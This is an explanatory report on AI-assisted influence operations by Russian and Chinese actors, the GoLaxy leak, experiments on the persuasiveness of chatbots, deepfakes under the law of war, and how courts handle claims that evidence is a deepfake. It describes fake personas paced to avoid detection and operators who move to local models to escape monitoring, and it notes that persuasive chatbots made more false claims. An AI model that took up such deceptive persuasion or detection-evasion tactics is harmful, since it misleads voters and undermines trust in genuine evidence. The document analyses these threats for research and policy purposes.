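Several governments have blamed the Russian state. At the end of 2024 the U.S. Treasury sanctioned the Moscow-based Center for Geopolitical Expertise, saying it had used generative AI to fill a network of sham news sites under the direction of Russian military intelligence. The French agency VIGINUM counted 77 operations by the group Storm-1516 between August 2023 and March 2025, and in December 2025 Germany formally accused Russia of using the group to interfere in that year's parliamentary election. Russia denies such accusations. The attribution to Russia is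 firmer than the one to Israel because separate governments reached it. However, they have published only part of their intelligence, while anyone can check most of the Citizen Lab's reasoning.

One of the sham sites, DCWeekly.org, gave researchers a rare chance to measure what AI did for a working propaganda outlet. The BBC and Clemson University exposed the site, which posed as a Washington newspaper, in December 2023. Members of Congress had repeated its false story that President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine bought two yachts with American aid money. In about September 2023, the site's operators had begun using a language model to rewrite articles from other outlets. They revealed this by publishing fragments of their instructions to the model.

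Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, compared the site before and after the change. They examined nearly 23,000 articles and found that output had roughly doubled, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. The site also covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, Americans read articles from each period and found the AI-assisted ones as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones.

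The increase in volume can't be confidently attributed to AI, because Wack and colleagues had no similar site without AI for comparison. The Gaza war broke out a few weeks after the switch to AI, and an American political site would probably have published more stories on more subjects that autumn anyway. More money or staff could have had the same effect. The survey result is less open to this objection, but it doesn't show that readership doubled along with the number of articles.

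Other Russian operators use AI in less dramatic ways. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operation, apparently run by a marketing company, whose TikTok channel for African audiences had an AI-generated newsreader who praised Russia. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that a pro-Russian group has used AI to imitate ABC and Politico. Paganini's *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts that had supported a fake index of countries' "sovereignty".

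### What the GoLaxy files prove

In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University a link to 399 pages of Chinese documents. He pasted passages into a language model to find out what they were, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. The documents came from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, and a disgruntled employee had apparently leaked them. Goldstein and his colleague Brett Benson released them that September as *The GoLaxy Documents*.

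The files describe the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro, which gathers posts from Chinese and Western platforms, profiles individual users, writes messages tailored to each of them, and delivers the messages through fake personas. The company claimed that the system could spot political developments, aim at targets in real time and counter-attack quickly. It also claimed to have profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress and to track more than 2,000 American public figures.

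These are a company's claims about its own product, and some were probably made to win contracts. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reports that the documents do describe actual campaigns. During China's Covid lockdowns, GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of Chinese policy, with little apparent effect. It identified some 180,000 Twitter accounts in a campaign to play down opposition to Hong Kong's 2020 security law. Before Taiwan's 2024 election, it recommended messages that would exploit divisions among voters.

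The documents do not establish that GoPro generated or distributed any of this material automatically. Most of the dated files are from 2020, 2022 and 2023. In 2020 no Chinese company had a language model capable of running convincing personas, so the Hong Kong campaign almost certainly relied on older methods. Former American officials told the Times they had seen no evidence of GoLaxy operations in the United States.

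Goldstein and Benson went further than the public evidence supports when they said, in an essay also published by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), that GoLaxy was already conducting the new kind of AI-driven operation. In *Outsourcing Influence*, written for the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, Ohlberg (2026) says that the fake accounts in the files were at an early stage and that fully autonomous systems still seem to be mostly in testing. GoLaxy struggled to create personas on Facebook and was short of money. To avoid detection, each persona had to post from one device, in one time zone, at a human pace, which made it harder to run thousands of them.

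GoLaxy told the Times that it was an independent business, had built no bot network, and had done no work on Hong Kong or any election. After the newspaper contacted it, the company removed references to its national security work from its website. Former officials said that American spy agencies had confirmed its work for China's main intelligence service. Its denial of government ties is therefore hard to believe. Even so, nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control, according to Defense One (2025), and a government that buys from a company does not necessarily direct every campaign the company runs.

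Ohlberg argues more broadly that GoLaxy is ordinary. Since 2016 Chinese officials at every level have had to respond quickly to public anger online, and thousands of offices, courts and hospitals buy software to monitor it. Many suppliers also sell tools for managing paid commenters. Some local authorities want the same service on Western platforms, partly because Chinese people abroad use them.

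### Chinese operators who used ChatGPT

OpenAI can read what its users type, so it can sometimes see how an operation is run. According to Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025), four of the ten malicious operations OpenAI reported in June 2025 probably came from China. That October, OpenAI described users who seemed to have links to Chinese government bodies and mostly wanted help with surveillance rather than deception.

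OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes the most detailed case. In October 2025, a person associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. The plan included sending Japanese politicians complaints from fake foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without its help.

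The user had pasted in many such reports on what the authorities called "cyber special operations". One mentioned 300 operators in one province. Others described operators flooding dissidents' accounts with abuse and filing false complaints to get the accounts suspended. According to the reports, operators had posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident that he or she had broken the law. They had also forged U.S. county court documents to persuade a platform to remove material, but did not complete the attempt.

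OpenAI could not confirm the forged court papers or the fake immigration officials, and the operators had reasons to exaggerate when reporting to superiors. But on X and other sites, it found accounts created at about the right time that had posted a rare hashtag from the Takaichi report. It also found traces of a 2023 campaign in which the operators claimed to have spread a false obituary and gravestone photographs of a living dissident, Jie Lijian. There is no evidence that AI was used to make those posts, which Voice of America reported on in October 2023, about two months after they appeared.

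OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes people who probably worked for a private Chinese firm with provincial governments as clients. They posed as Americans and complained on X that data centres were raising electricity bills. A separate group of accounts posted cartoons against American tariffs. The users behind them wrote like people connected with the Chinese police, but OpenAI could not establish who employed them.

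OpenAI has a stake in these findings because it builds data centres, its own reputation was a target in the June case, and it presents the bans as part of a contest between democratic and authoritarian AI. Outsiders cannot read the prompts to check its interpretation. The matches between prompts and public posts are good evidence that the campaigns existed. The evidence linking a ChatGPT user to a Chinese police force is weaker, and OpenAI worded that claim cautiously.

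ChatGPT's refusal had little effect. According to the user's reports, the teams preferred Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, which they ran on their own computers, where no company could monitor them or close their accounts.

### How many people saw the messages

Most of the measured audiences are tiny. The table gives the best available figure for each operation, though platforms may have deleted posts before anyone counted their views.

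| Operation | Suspected operator | Main evidence | Measured reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISONBREAK | Israeli agency or supervised contractor | Timing and account data | Usually very low; the most popular posts had 20,000 to 60,000 views |
| Storm-1516 | Russian state | Government findings, partly unpublished | No overall count; some stories reached members of Congress |
| Rybar | Russian media network, with no proof that the state directed it | ChatGPT prompts matched to posts | 57 to more than 150,000 views for posts written together |
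| GoLaxy | Chinese company with state clients | Leaked files and former officials | Unknown |
| Campaign against Takaichi | Person associated with Chinese law enforcement | ChatGPT prompts matched to a hashtag | At most 108 views on an art site and four on YouTube |
| Data centre and tariff posts | Probable Chinese contractor; separate group of unknown affiliation | ChatGPT prompts matched to posts | Little or no engagement |

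In the Rybar operation, a user asked ChatGPT for seven short posts at once, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. One post got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827. This was close to a natural experiment because the same model had written both posts at the same time, so the difference in views came mainly from the audiences the accounts already had. The operators still needed followers to reach many readers, even though AI had made the posts easier to write.

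The operation OpenAI rated most serious hardly used AI for its public messages. In October 2026 the company banned Russian accounts connected to a supposed research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. OpenAI placed the operation in Category 5 of a six-step scale of how far a campaign spreads, the first it had rated so high. The campaign with the tariff cartoons was in Category 1. An Iranian operation banned at the same time had placed almost 100 articles under false names.

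Views are a poor measure of success when an operation targets one person. In one report, the Chinese operators counted more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 drew over 300 shares or comments. But they also claimed that some dissidents had posted less, or stopped entirely, after sustained harassment. If that is true, the harassment worked even though hardly anyone except its victims read it.

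### Whether AI-written messages persuade

Experiments leave little doubt that AI can write persuasive propaganda. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) started with six English-language articles from covert campaigns that probably came from Russia or Iran. The study had 8,221 American participants, according to Stanford HAI. Some read an original article and others read one on the same subject by GPT-3, a model from 2020. Among people who read nothing on the subject, 24.4% agreed with the article's main claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the real propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. When a person edited the instructions or picked the best results, the AI articles were about as persuasive as the originals.

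Newer models can also respond to a person's arguments. In a study that Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published in 2025, nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The conversations changed opinions considerably more than reading a fixed message by the same model did, and more than a third of the change remained a month later. The most persuasive models worked by packing their replies with factual claims, and they also tended to make more false claims. In another 2025 experiment, by Hause Lin and colleagues, a chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar chatbots moved opposition voters in Canada and Poland by about ten points.

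These results make GoLaxy's plans more worrying than its record, because a persona that answers a person's objections should persuade better than a slogan posted under a hashtag. But a persona on X would first have to find someone willing to talk to a stranger about politics. Nobody appears to have measured how often covert personas find such people or whether they change anyone's mind.

### Ruses, perfidy and the fake surrender

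On 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers put a deepfake of President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms on the website of the television channel Ukraine 24. The head looked too large for the body, and the voice sounded wrong. Zelensky responded with a genuine video the same day, and Meta removed copies of the deepfake from its platforms. Ukrainian officials had warned two weeks earlier that Russia might try this, but nobody has publicly proved who made the video.

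If Russian forces were responsible, the law of war probably allowed the video, even though the invasion itself was unlawful. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that binds both Russia and Ukraine, permits ruses and names misinformation as an example. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading the enemy to trust in a protection that the law of war provides, with the intent to betray that trust, such as by pretending to surrender or to be a civilian in order to attack.

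A Ukrainian soldier who surrendered because he believed the video would have been deceived about his president's wishes, but he would still have been right to believe that the law protected him as a prisoner. Capturing him would not betray his trust in that protection. Killing him after he surrendered would be a war crime, whether or not a deepfake had persuaded him.

A fake ceasefire order is more dangerous. Suppose one side clones an enemy commander's voice and radios his company. If the voice tells the soldiers to hold their fire to save ammunition, this is a false order, which armies have long treated as a ruse. If it says both sides have agreed to a truce so that the soldiers can collect their wounded, and the attackers then shoot them as they leave their trenches, it is perfidy, because the soldiers exposed themselves believing the enemy had a legal duty not to fire. The U.S. Army's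 1956 manual on the law of war called broadcasting a false armistice treacherous.

A fake message from the Red Cross is the clearest case. An AI-generated video in which a Red Cross official directs wounded soldiers to an evacuation point would be perfidy if the enemy used it to kill or capture them there. It would be unlawful even if nobody came, because Article 38 separately forbids improper use of the emblem. A voice message would show no emblem, but the First Geneva Convention also prohibits unauthorised use of the name "Red Cross". Such fakes also endanger people other than their targets, since soldiers who have been tricked once may ignore or fire on a real ambulance.

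Article 37 prohibits perfidy only when it is used to kill, injure or capture an adversary, so it does not fit PRISONBREAK's appeal to Tehran's civilians. Israel and Iran are also not parties to the protocol, though most of its rules on perfidy bind them as customary law. A stronger objection is that the posts directed civilians towards a site that aircraft had just bombed and described it as safe. Customary law requires armies to take constant care to spare civilians during military operations, and the posts are hard to reconcile with that duty if the Israeli military or someone acting for it wrote them.

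### When propaganda becomes unlawful intervention

Outside armed conflict, the main legal limit on influence operations is the rule against intervention. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a state may not use coercion to interfere in matters another state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political system and foreign policy. Dishonest persuasion is not coercion, so anonymous posts insulting Takaichi and a website publishing lies about Zelensky owning yachts probably do not break the rule.

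Lawyers disagree about whether election deception is coercive. A video that falsely accuses a candidate of a crime leaves voters free to choose, though on bad information. A cloned voice of an election official giving the wrong polling date could stop people from voting, and is easier to call coercive. Most of Storm-1516's known videos are of the first kind. The fake Pennsylvania ballots come closer to coercion because they attacked confidence in the count, but they didn't prevent anyone from voting.

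Inciting a revolt is more serious. A 1970 UN General Assembly declaration, which the court treated as reflecting customary law, prohibits states from inciting armed activity aimed at violently overthrowing another government. PRISONBREAK called for an uprising and for a crowd to break open a prison, so it comes closer to violating this prohibition than anything in the Russian or Chinese cases. Israel could argue that the two countries were already at war, but the network began posting in earnest five months before the war and continued after the ceasefire.

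Any legal claim would also need firmer attribution than most of these operations have. Under the usual rules of state responsibility, a private group's conduct counts as the state's if the group acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A finding that an operation was "most likely" run by an Israeli agency or contractor would not meet that test, nor would GoLaxy's list of government clients or Meta's finding about people associated with the U.S. military.

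## The liar's dividend: public and courtroom doubt about genuine evidence

Fake recordings can make people distrust real ones, just as a fake Red Cross message can make soldiers distrust a real ambulance. In a 2019 article on deepfakes, the American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron gave the name "liar's dividend" to the advantage a liar gains when people know that fakes exist and so may doubt genuine recordings. They pointed out that the dividend grows as the public learns about deepfakes, so teaching people to be careful also helps liars.

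Politicians were denying genuine recordings before most voters had heard of deepfakes. In 2017 the Spanish foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, dismissed images of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos". An American mayor, Jim Fouts, called tapes of his insulting remarks about women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had authenticated them. The same doubt can also harm governments. After Gabon's government released a video to show that its president was healthy, the allegation that it was a deepfake helped to spur a failed coup.

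### Politicians who call true stories fake

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether it works for politicians to call true stories fake. They ran five online experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Most read about it, but 3,467 watched the video. Some then saw no response from the politician, and others saw a statement, invented by the researchers, in which the politician called the story fake. One version stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and the other blamed the politician's opponents and appealed to loyal supporters.

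The table gives results from the first experiment, in February 2021, and its exact repetition in November 2022. Each figure is the increase in support for the politician after a statement, compared with silence. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Political psychologists usually call 0.1 a small effect and 0.2 a medium one.

| Statement | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
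|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell what is true | +0.19 | +0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| My opponents are behind this | +0.15 | +0.21 | No clear effect | +0.14 |

In the 2021 experiment, about 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician. Calling the story fake reduced this to between 32% and 34%, and worked better than apologising. But participants did not consistently believe the scandal less, so some may have supported a politician they liked without changing their minds about the facts. In another experiment, a fact-check removed the gain in support.

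The video results are reassuring, but they are old. In 2021, 22% of participants had not heard of software that makes fake videos, compared with 8% in 2022, and the one successful denial of a video came in the later experiment. Schiff and colleagues mention greater awareness as a possible reason, along with the election that had just taken place and differences between the two groups of participants. The wording may also have mattered, because the politician had to claim that someone had made a deepfake of him, which is bolder than calling a written story untrue. No one appears to have published a large replication of the video experiment using today's much better generators.

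People can also doubt genuine material without prompting from a liar. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, describes people who reject true but unwelcome information because they take it for a deepfake. In experiments published in 2022, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found that warning voters about deepfakes made them more likely to disbelieve real videos and did not help them spot fakes. Müller and Choong's voice game showed a similar drop in trust in genuine speech.

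### The fake witness in Mendones

Courts have seen at least one clear attempt to pass off a deepfake as testimony. In *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield*, a California civil case, plaintiffs who had no lawyer asked the court in March 2025 to rule in their favour without a trial. Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected that they had altered nine of their exhibits or generated them with AI, according to Austin's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions*.

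Two of the nine were videos that purported to show a witness, Geri Haas, giving her account. Kolakowski wrote that the people in the suspect videos "lack expressiveness, are monotone" and seem robotic (Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*). The mouth movements did not match the words, and the footage looped. Kolakowski could also compare these clips with another exhibit that seemed to show the real Haas. EDRM, an organisation for lawyers who handle electronic evidence, quotes Kolakowski's account of a June hearing at which one plaintiff, Maridol Mendones, said that some of the witnesses in the exhibits were dead or out of reach.

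The plaintiffs then tried to blame Haas for one video. The file's metadata indicated that it was recorded on an iPhone 6 Plus. According to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025), Judge Kolakowski pointed out that Apple's AI features need a phone several generations newer. On 9 September 2025 she dismissed the case with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot bring it again.

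*Mendones* shows that a judge can catch a crude fake, but a better one could have defeated most of her methods. Current generators can produce natural lip movements, and a careful forger can edit a file's metadata. The most durable clue was that the plaintiffs could not produce the witnesses. That check works even against a perfect fake, as long as someone insists on hearing from the person in the video.

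### The deepfake defence

Lawyers call the claim that genuine evidence is AI-made the "deepfake defence". Judges have mostly dismissed it when nothing supports it. In 2023 Tesla's lawyers resisted questions about recorded remarks by Elon Musk on the safety of its cars, partly on the grounds that his fame made him a likely target for deepfakes. The California judge found the argument troubling because it would let any famous person disown their public statements. A lawyer for Guy Reffitt, a defendant charged over the January 2021 attack on the U.S. Capitol, suggested that some of the evidence might be deepfakes, but the jury convicted him.

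*Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes a harder case, *State v. Amyda*, before the Iowa Supreme Court. A woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothes, her body and the distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never found the device that had recorded the video and could not trace the file's history. The defendant argued that the prosecution needed a witness to the abuse or to the recording, and that AI could have produced the clip. The court upheld his conviction, holding that the woman's detailed identification was enough and that the defence had offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated the video.

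The result is probably right, because otherwise a defendant could exclude almost any recording of a sleeping victim by suggesting that AI made it. But the woman could not say from memory whether the abuse in the video had happened. Her testimony proved that the video showed her room and his tattoo, which a forger with photographs of both could now reproduce. The defence needed some reason to suspect forgery but had none.

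Canadian judges have taken a similar approach. In *R v Medow* (2025), an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes exist and are improving, but rejected unsupported claims that police body-camera footage had been manipulated. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) reports that the council's new guidance cites the case. Judges should decide claims of fakery on the rest of the evidence, rather than accepting them merely because the technology exists or dismissing them automatically.

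Courts also limit general attempts to make jurors doubt everything. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld a trial judge's refusal to let the defence demonstrate how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing tied the demonstration to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), the defence won after telling jurors, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured", and the judge set the verdict aside. Mitchell, a law student writing for a Berkeley technology law journal, adds that professional rules already forbid lawyers from making frivolous arguments, and that judges can issue standing orders requiring a hearing before anyone mentions deepfakes to a jury.

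### What the federal rules require

In American courts, a party offering evidence must authenticate it, which means showing that it is what the party says it is. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find the item genuine, and the jury then decides whether it is. Testimony from a witness who saw the event can be enough, and so can distinctive features like the tattoo in *Amyda*. Some items, including sealed public records and newspapers, need no witness. For body-camera footage, an officer will usually testify that the video fairly shows what happened, so a juror who distrusts the police must rely on an officer's word that the recording is real.

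The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a group of judges and lawyers, has considered two changes, one of which, proposed Rule 901(c), deals with deepfakes. The committee's May 2026 report (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026) set out a working draft with two steps. First, a party who says that generative AI fabricated an item must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it did. If the party succeeds, the other side must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. A witness who merely recognises the scene would not ordinarily be enough at that point, because the witness may be sincerely mistaken about a deepfake.

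If the man accused of robbing the petrol station says the footage is fake, his denial would not trigger an inquiry under the draft. A shop employee's testimony that the camera was broken that night probably would, and the prosecutor might then have to produce the original file and explain where it had been. Without such a witness, the man would probably have to pay for a forensic expert. The draft also covers only generative AI, so a clip that an officer altered by hand, as the Warwick researchers altered theirs, would stay under the old standard.

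Proposed Rule 707 addresses evidence acknowledged to be machine-generated, such as a face-recognition match or an AI voice comparison. A human expert must show that their methods are reliable, but a prosecutor may be able to avoid that test by calling the technician who ran the program. As first published, Rule 707 would have applied the expert standard to machine output offered without an expert. The revised draft covers only AI, ordinarily requires an expert to explain the system, and adds a duty to notify the other side. The rule would matter if police used software to identify the robber from blurred footage, but it would not help anyone detect a forgery.

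| | Rule 707 | Rule 901(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Unreliable output from acknowledged AI | AI fakes offered as genuine |
| Public comment | August 2025 to February 2026 | Never published for comment |
| Decision in May 2026 | Committee revised it but did not send it forward | Committee kept it in reserve |

Neither rule was in force, or close to it, in early December 2026. The revised Rule 707 would need another round of public comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that it would not take effect for more than three years. The committee arranged a symposium for October to ask outside experts whether either rule was needed. Later that autumn, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

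The committee's main reason for waiting is that deepfake disputes are rare. In a Federal Judicial Center survey, only 15 of 931 judges reported having dealt with one. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* reports that most would not act on an unsupported objection. The law firm Baker Botts notes that a majority of the judges nonetheless favoured a rule. In October 2026 OpenAI, which itself sells image generators, warned that courts may have no reliable way to spot deepfakes (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake*, 2026). If OpenAI is right, the survey counts the disputes that judges noticed but is little help in estimating how many fakes went unchallenged.

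One of the survey responses concerned a fake that Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, traces to a federal case in Texas. A confidential informant deceived the government with fabricated audio and video convincing enough to produce an indictment for something that never happened. The government later dropped the case without giving a reason on the record, and the fabrication became public only when a court sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established whether the informant used AI.

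### When the state is the forger

In January 2026 the White House posted an altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer whom the government was prosecuting. Federal agents had arrested her over a protest that interrupted a service at a church in St Paul, Minnesota, where an immigration official was a pastor. The homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, posted a photograph of the arrest in which Levy Armstrong looked composed. The White House then posted a version in which she appeared to be sobbing, without disclosing the change. Journalists who compared the two pictures found them otherwise the same.

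The White House did not deny the alteration. A communications official, Kaelan Dorr, replied online that "the memes will continue". Levy Armstrong's lawyer, Jordan Kushner, said she had been calm and called the picture defamatory. Because the picture was publicity rather than evidence, her defence would gain little by challenging its authenticity in court. It could be more useful for arguing that officials were trying to prejudice the public against her, though no court appears to have ruled on that.

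Calling the picture a meme is a poor excuse. A reader can recognise a cartoon as a joke, but this picture looked like an ordinary news photograph of a real arrest, and the government had released the genuine one the same day. The excuse also weakens the government's position the next time a defendant says an official picture is false.

State fabrication strengthens the deepfake defence because it supplies the link missing in *Peterson*. The claim that anyone could have faked a video describes only a general possibility. If the police force that produced the video is known to make deepfakes, the defendant can show that it had the software, the skill and the willingness to deceive. That would not prove the video fake, and by itself it probably would not meet the first step of draft Rule 901(c). A judge might still let the defence lawyer question the officer who handled the file about the force's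 use of deepfakes. American rules restrict the use of past bad acts to argue that someone probably did the same again, but they allow such evidence for other purposes, such as proving opportunity.

Many Americans already distrust the institutions that would ask them to believe genuine evidence. In Gallup surveys, 45% had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the police in 2025, and only 35% were confident in the courts in 2024, down from 59% in 2020. Doubt about images and videos is also widespread. In a 2019 survey that Schiff and colleagues cite, 90% said that altered images and videos cause confusion. These surveys don't measure whether people believe police recordings in particular, and a person with little confidence in the police may still believe body camera footage.

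### How far a juror should lower her belief

A juror who learns that a police force makes deepfakes for interrogations should trust its videos less, but how much less depends on how often a fake reaches court unnoticed. Suppose that in 10,000 robbery cases the other evidence makes each suspect 10% likely to be guilty, which gives 1,000 guilty suspects and 9,000 innocent ones. Assume that a security camera clearly recorded half of the guilty suspects, and that one innocent suspect in a thousand looks enough like the real robber to be mistaken for him on video.

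If nobody makes fakes, 509 suspects appear to be on video committing the robbery, and 500 of them are guilty. A juror who knows only these facts should be about 98% sure that any one of them is guilty.

Now suppose detectives make a fake video when they have no genuine one, and in 1% of those cases it is mistakenly entered as evidence. They make fakes of innocent and guilty suspects alike, because they don't know which are which. This adds about five guilty suspects and 90 innocent ones to those on video, so 505 of the roughly 604 are guilty. The juror's belief that a suspect on video is guilty should fall to 84%.

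| Share of cases without genuine footage in which a fake reaches the jury | Chance that a suspect shown on video is guilty |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 84% |
| 1 in 20 | 53% |

The fakes lower the juror's belief so much because most suspects in this example are innocent, so most of the fakes show innocent people. The juror's belief would fall much less in a case with strong evidence besides the video.

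Of the five forgeries found in about 9,600 Virginia Beach case files, one is known to have reached a judge. If fake videos reached juries at a rate of one in 9,600, the juror's belief would fall only from 98.2% to 98.1%. The true rate there may have been higher, and jurors would have no way to know the rate in their own county. Police who make fakes in secret can't reassure jurors with a figure, and jurors who hear of the practice may imagine a rate far above the real one.

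The source of a recording matters more than this average. If the shop owner brings the original from a storage service that the police could not edit, the juror can ignore the police force's fakes and return to 98%. If only the police ever had the file, the reduced figure applies. A juror who doubts every video equally will therefore mistakenly acquit some guilty people whose recordings the police could not have forged.

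*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies similar arithmetic to voters. It defines the dividend as the probability that an unsigned recording that has passed a detector is still fake. Cameras can attach a digital signature that shows where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it. Once most genuine recordings are signed, a liar gains nothing by denying a signed recording, but unsigned recordings become easier to deny. Signatures only partly solve the problem for police evidence. A signature from a police camera proves little to someone who suspects the police of controlling the camera, and genuine footage from old shop cameras that don't sign their files would lose credibility.

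### Whether evidence law has seen this before

Sceptics have a strong case that courts will cope. Forged letters, retouched photographs and spliced tapes all reached courts, yet genuine ones remained useful as evidence. Courts learned to ask who made an item, who kept it and whether other evidence agreed with it, and they punished forgers. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin thinks American evidence rules can mostly handle AI forgeries. He thinks the real gap is that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit.

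The record so far supports Bellin. Judges have rejected bare claims of fakery without needing new rules, Kolakowski caught the *Mendones* videos, and most of the politicians in the experiments gained nothing by denying a video. The main objection is that these are the cases in which the system worked. The rules leave authenticity to judges, lawyers and jurors, and the law professors Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier question the assumption that these people can tell genuine from synthetic media, or at least recognise when they can't (Legal Theory Blog, *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion*, 2026). The laboratory results on people's ability to spot fakes make that assumption doubtful.

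Forgery also used to be more expensive. A convincing fake film of a robbery once required actors and a studio, so jurors could reasonably assume that nobody had staged one for an ordinary trial. Much of the trust in film that seemed to come from formal authentication came from that assumption, which no longer holds.

Warning jurors about deepfakes could backfire. Maura Grossman, a lawyer and expert on electronic evidence, told Thomson Reuters that overdoing the warnings would make jurors "so skeptical of everything" that they would question legitimate evidence. But she also did not want jurors left to examine videos with a magnifying glass and no guidance. A warning about a specific item that someone has credibly challenged would probably do less harm than a general lecture on deepfakes.

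An audit could help settle this argument. Experts could take a random sample of recordings that courts admitted without dispute and trace each to its source. If they found almost no fakes, the committee would be right to wait. Even a few fakes per thousand recordings, though, would show that the survey of judges had missed most of the problem.

The second is an experiment with mock jurors. All of them would see the same evidence, including a genuine police video. One group would be told nothing about deepfakes, another that deepfakes exist, and a third that this police force uses them in interrogations. Half of each group would also be told that the recording came directly from an independent source. If only the jurors who knew that the force used deepfakes voted to convict less often, the cause would be the police's deception rather than AI in general. If the independent source restored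 their confidence, courts would have a practical way to protect genuine recordings.
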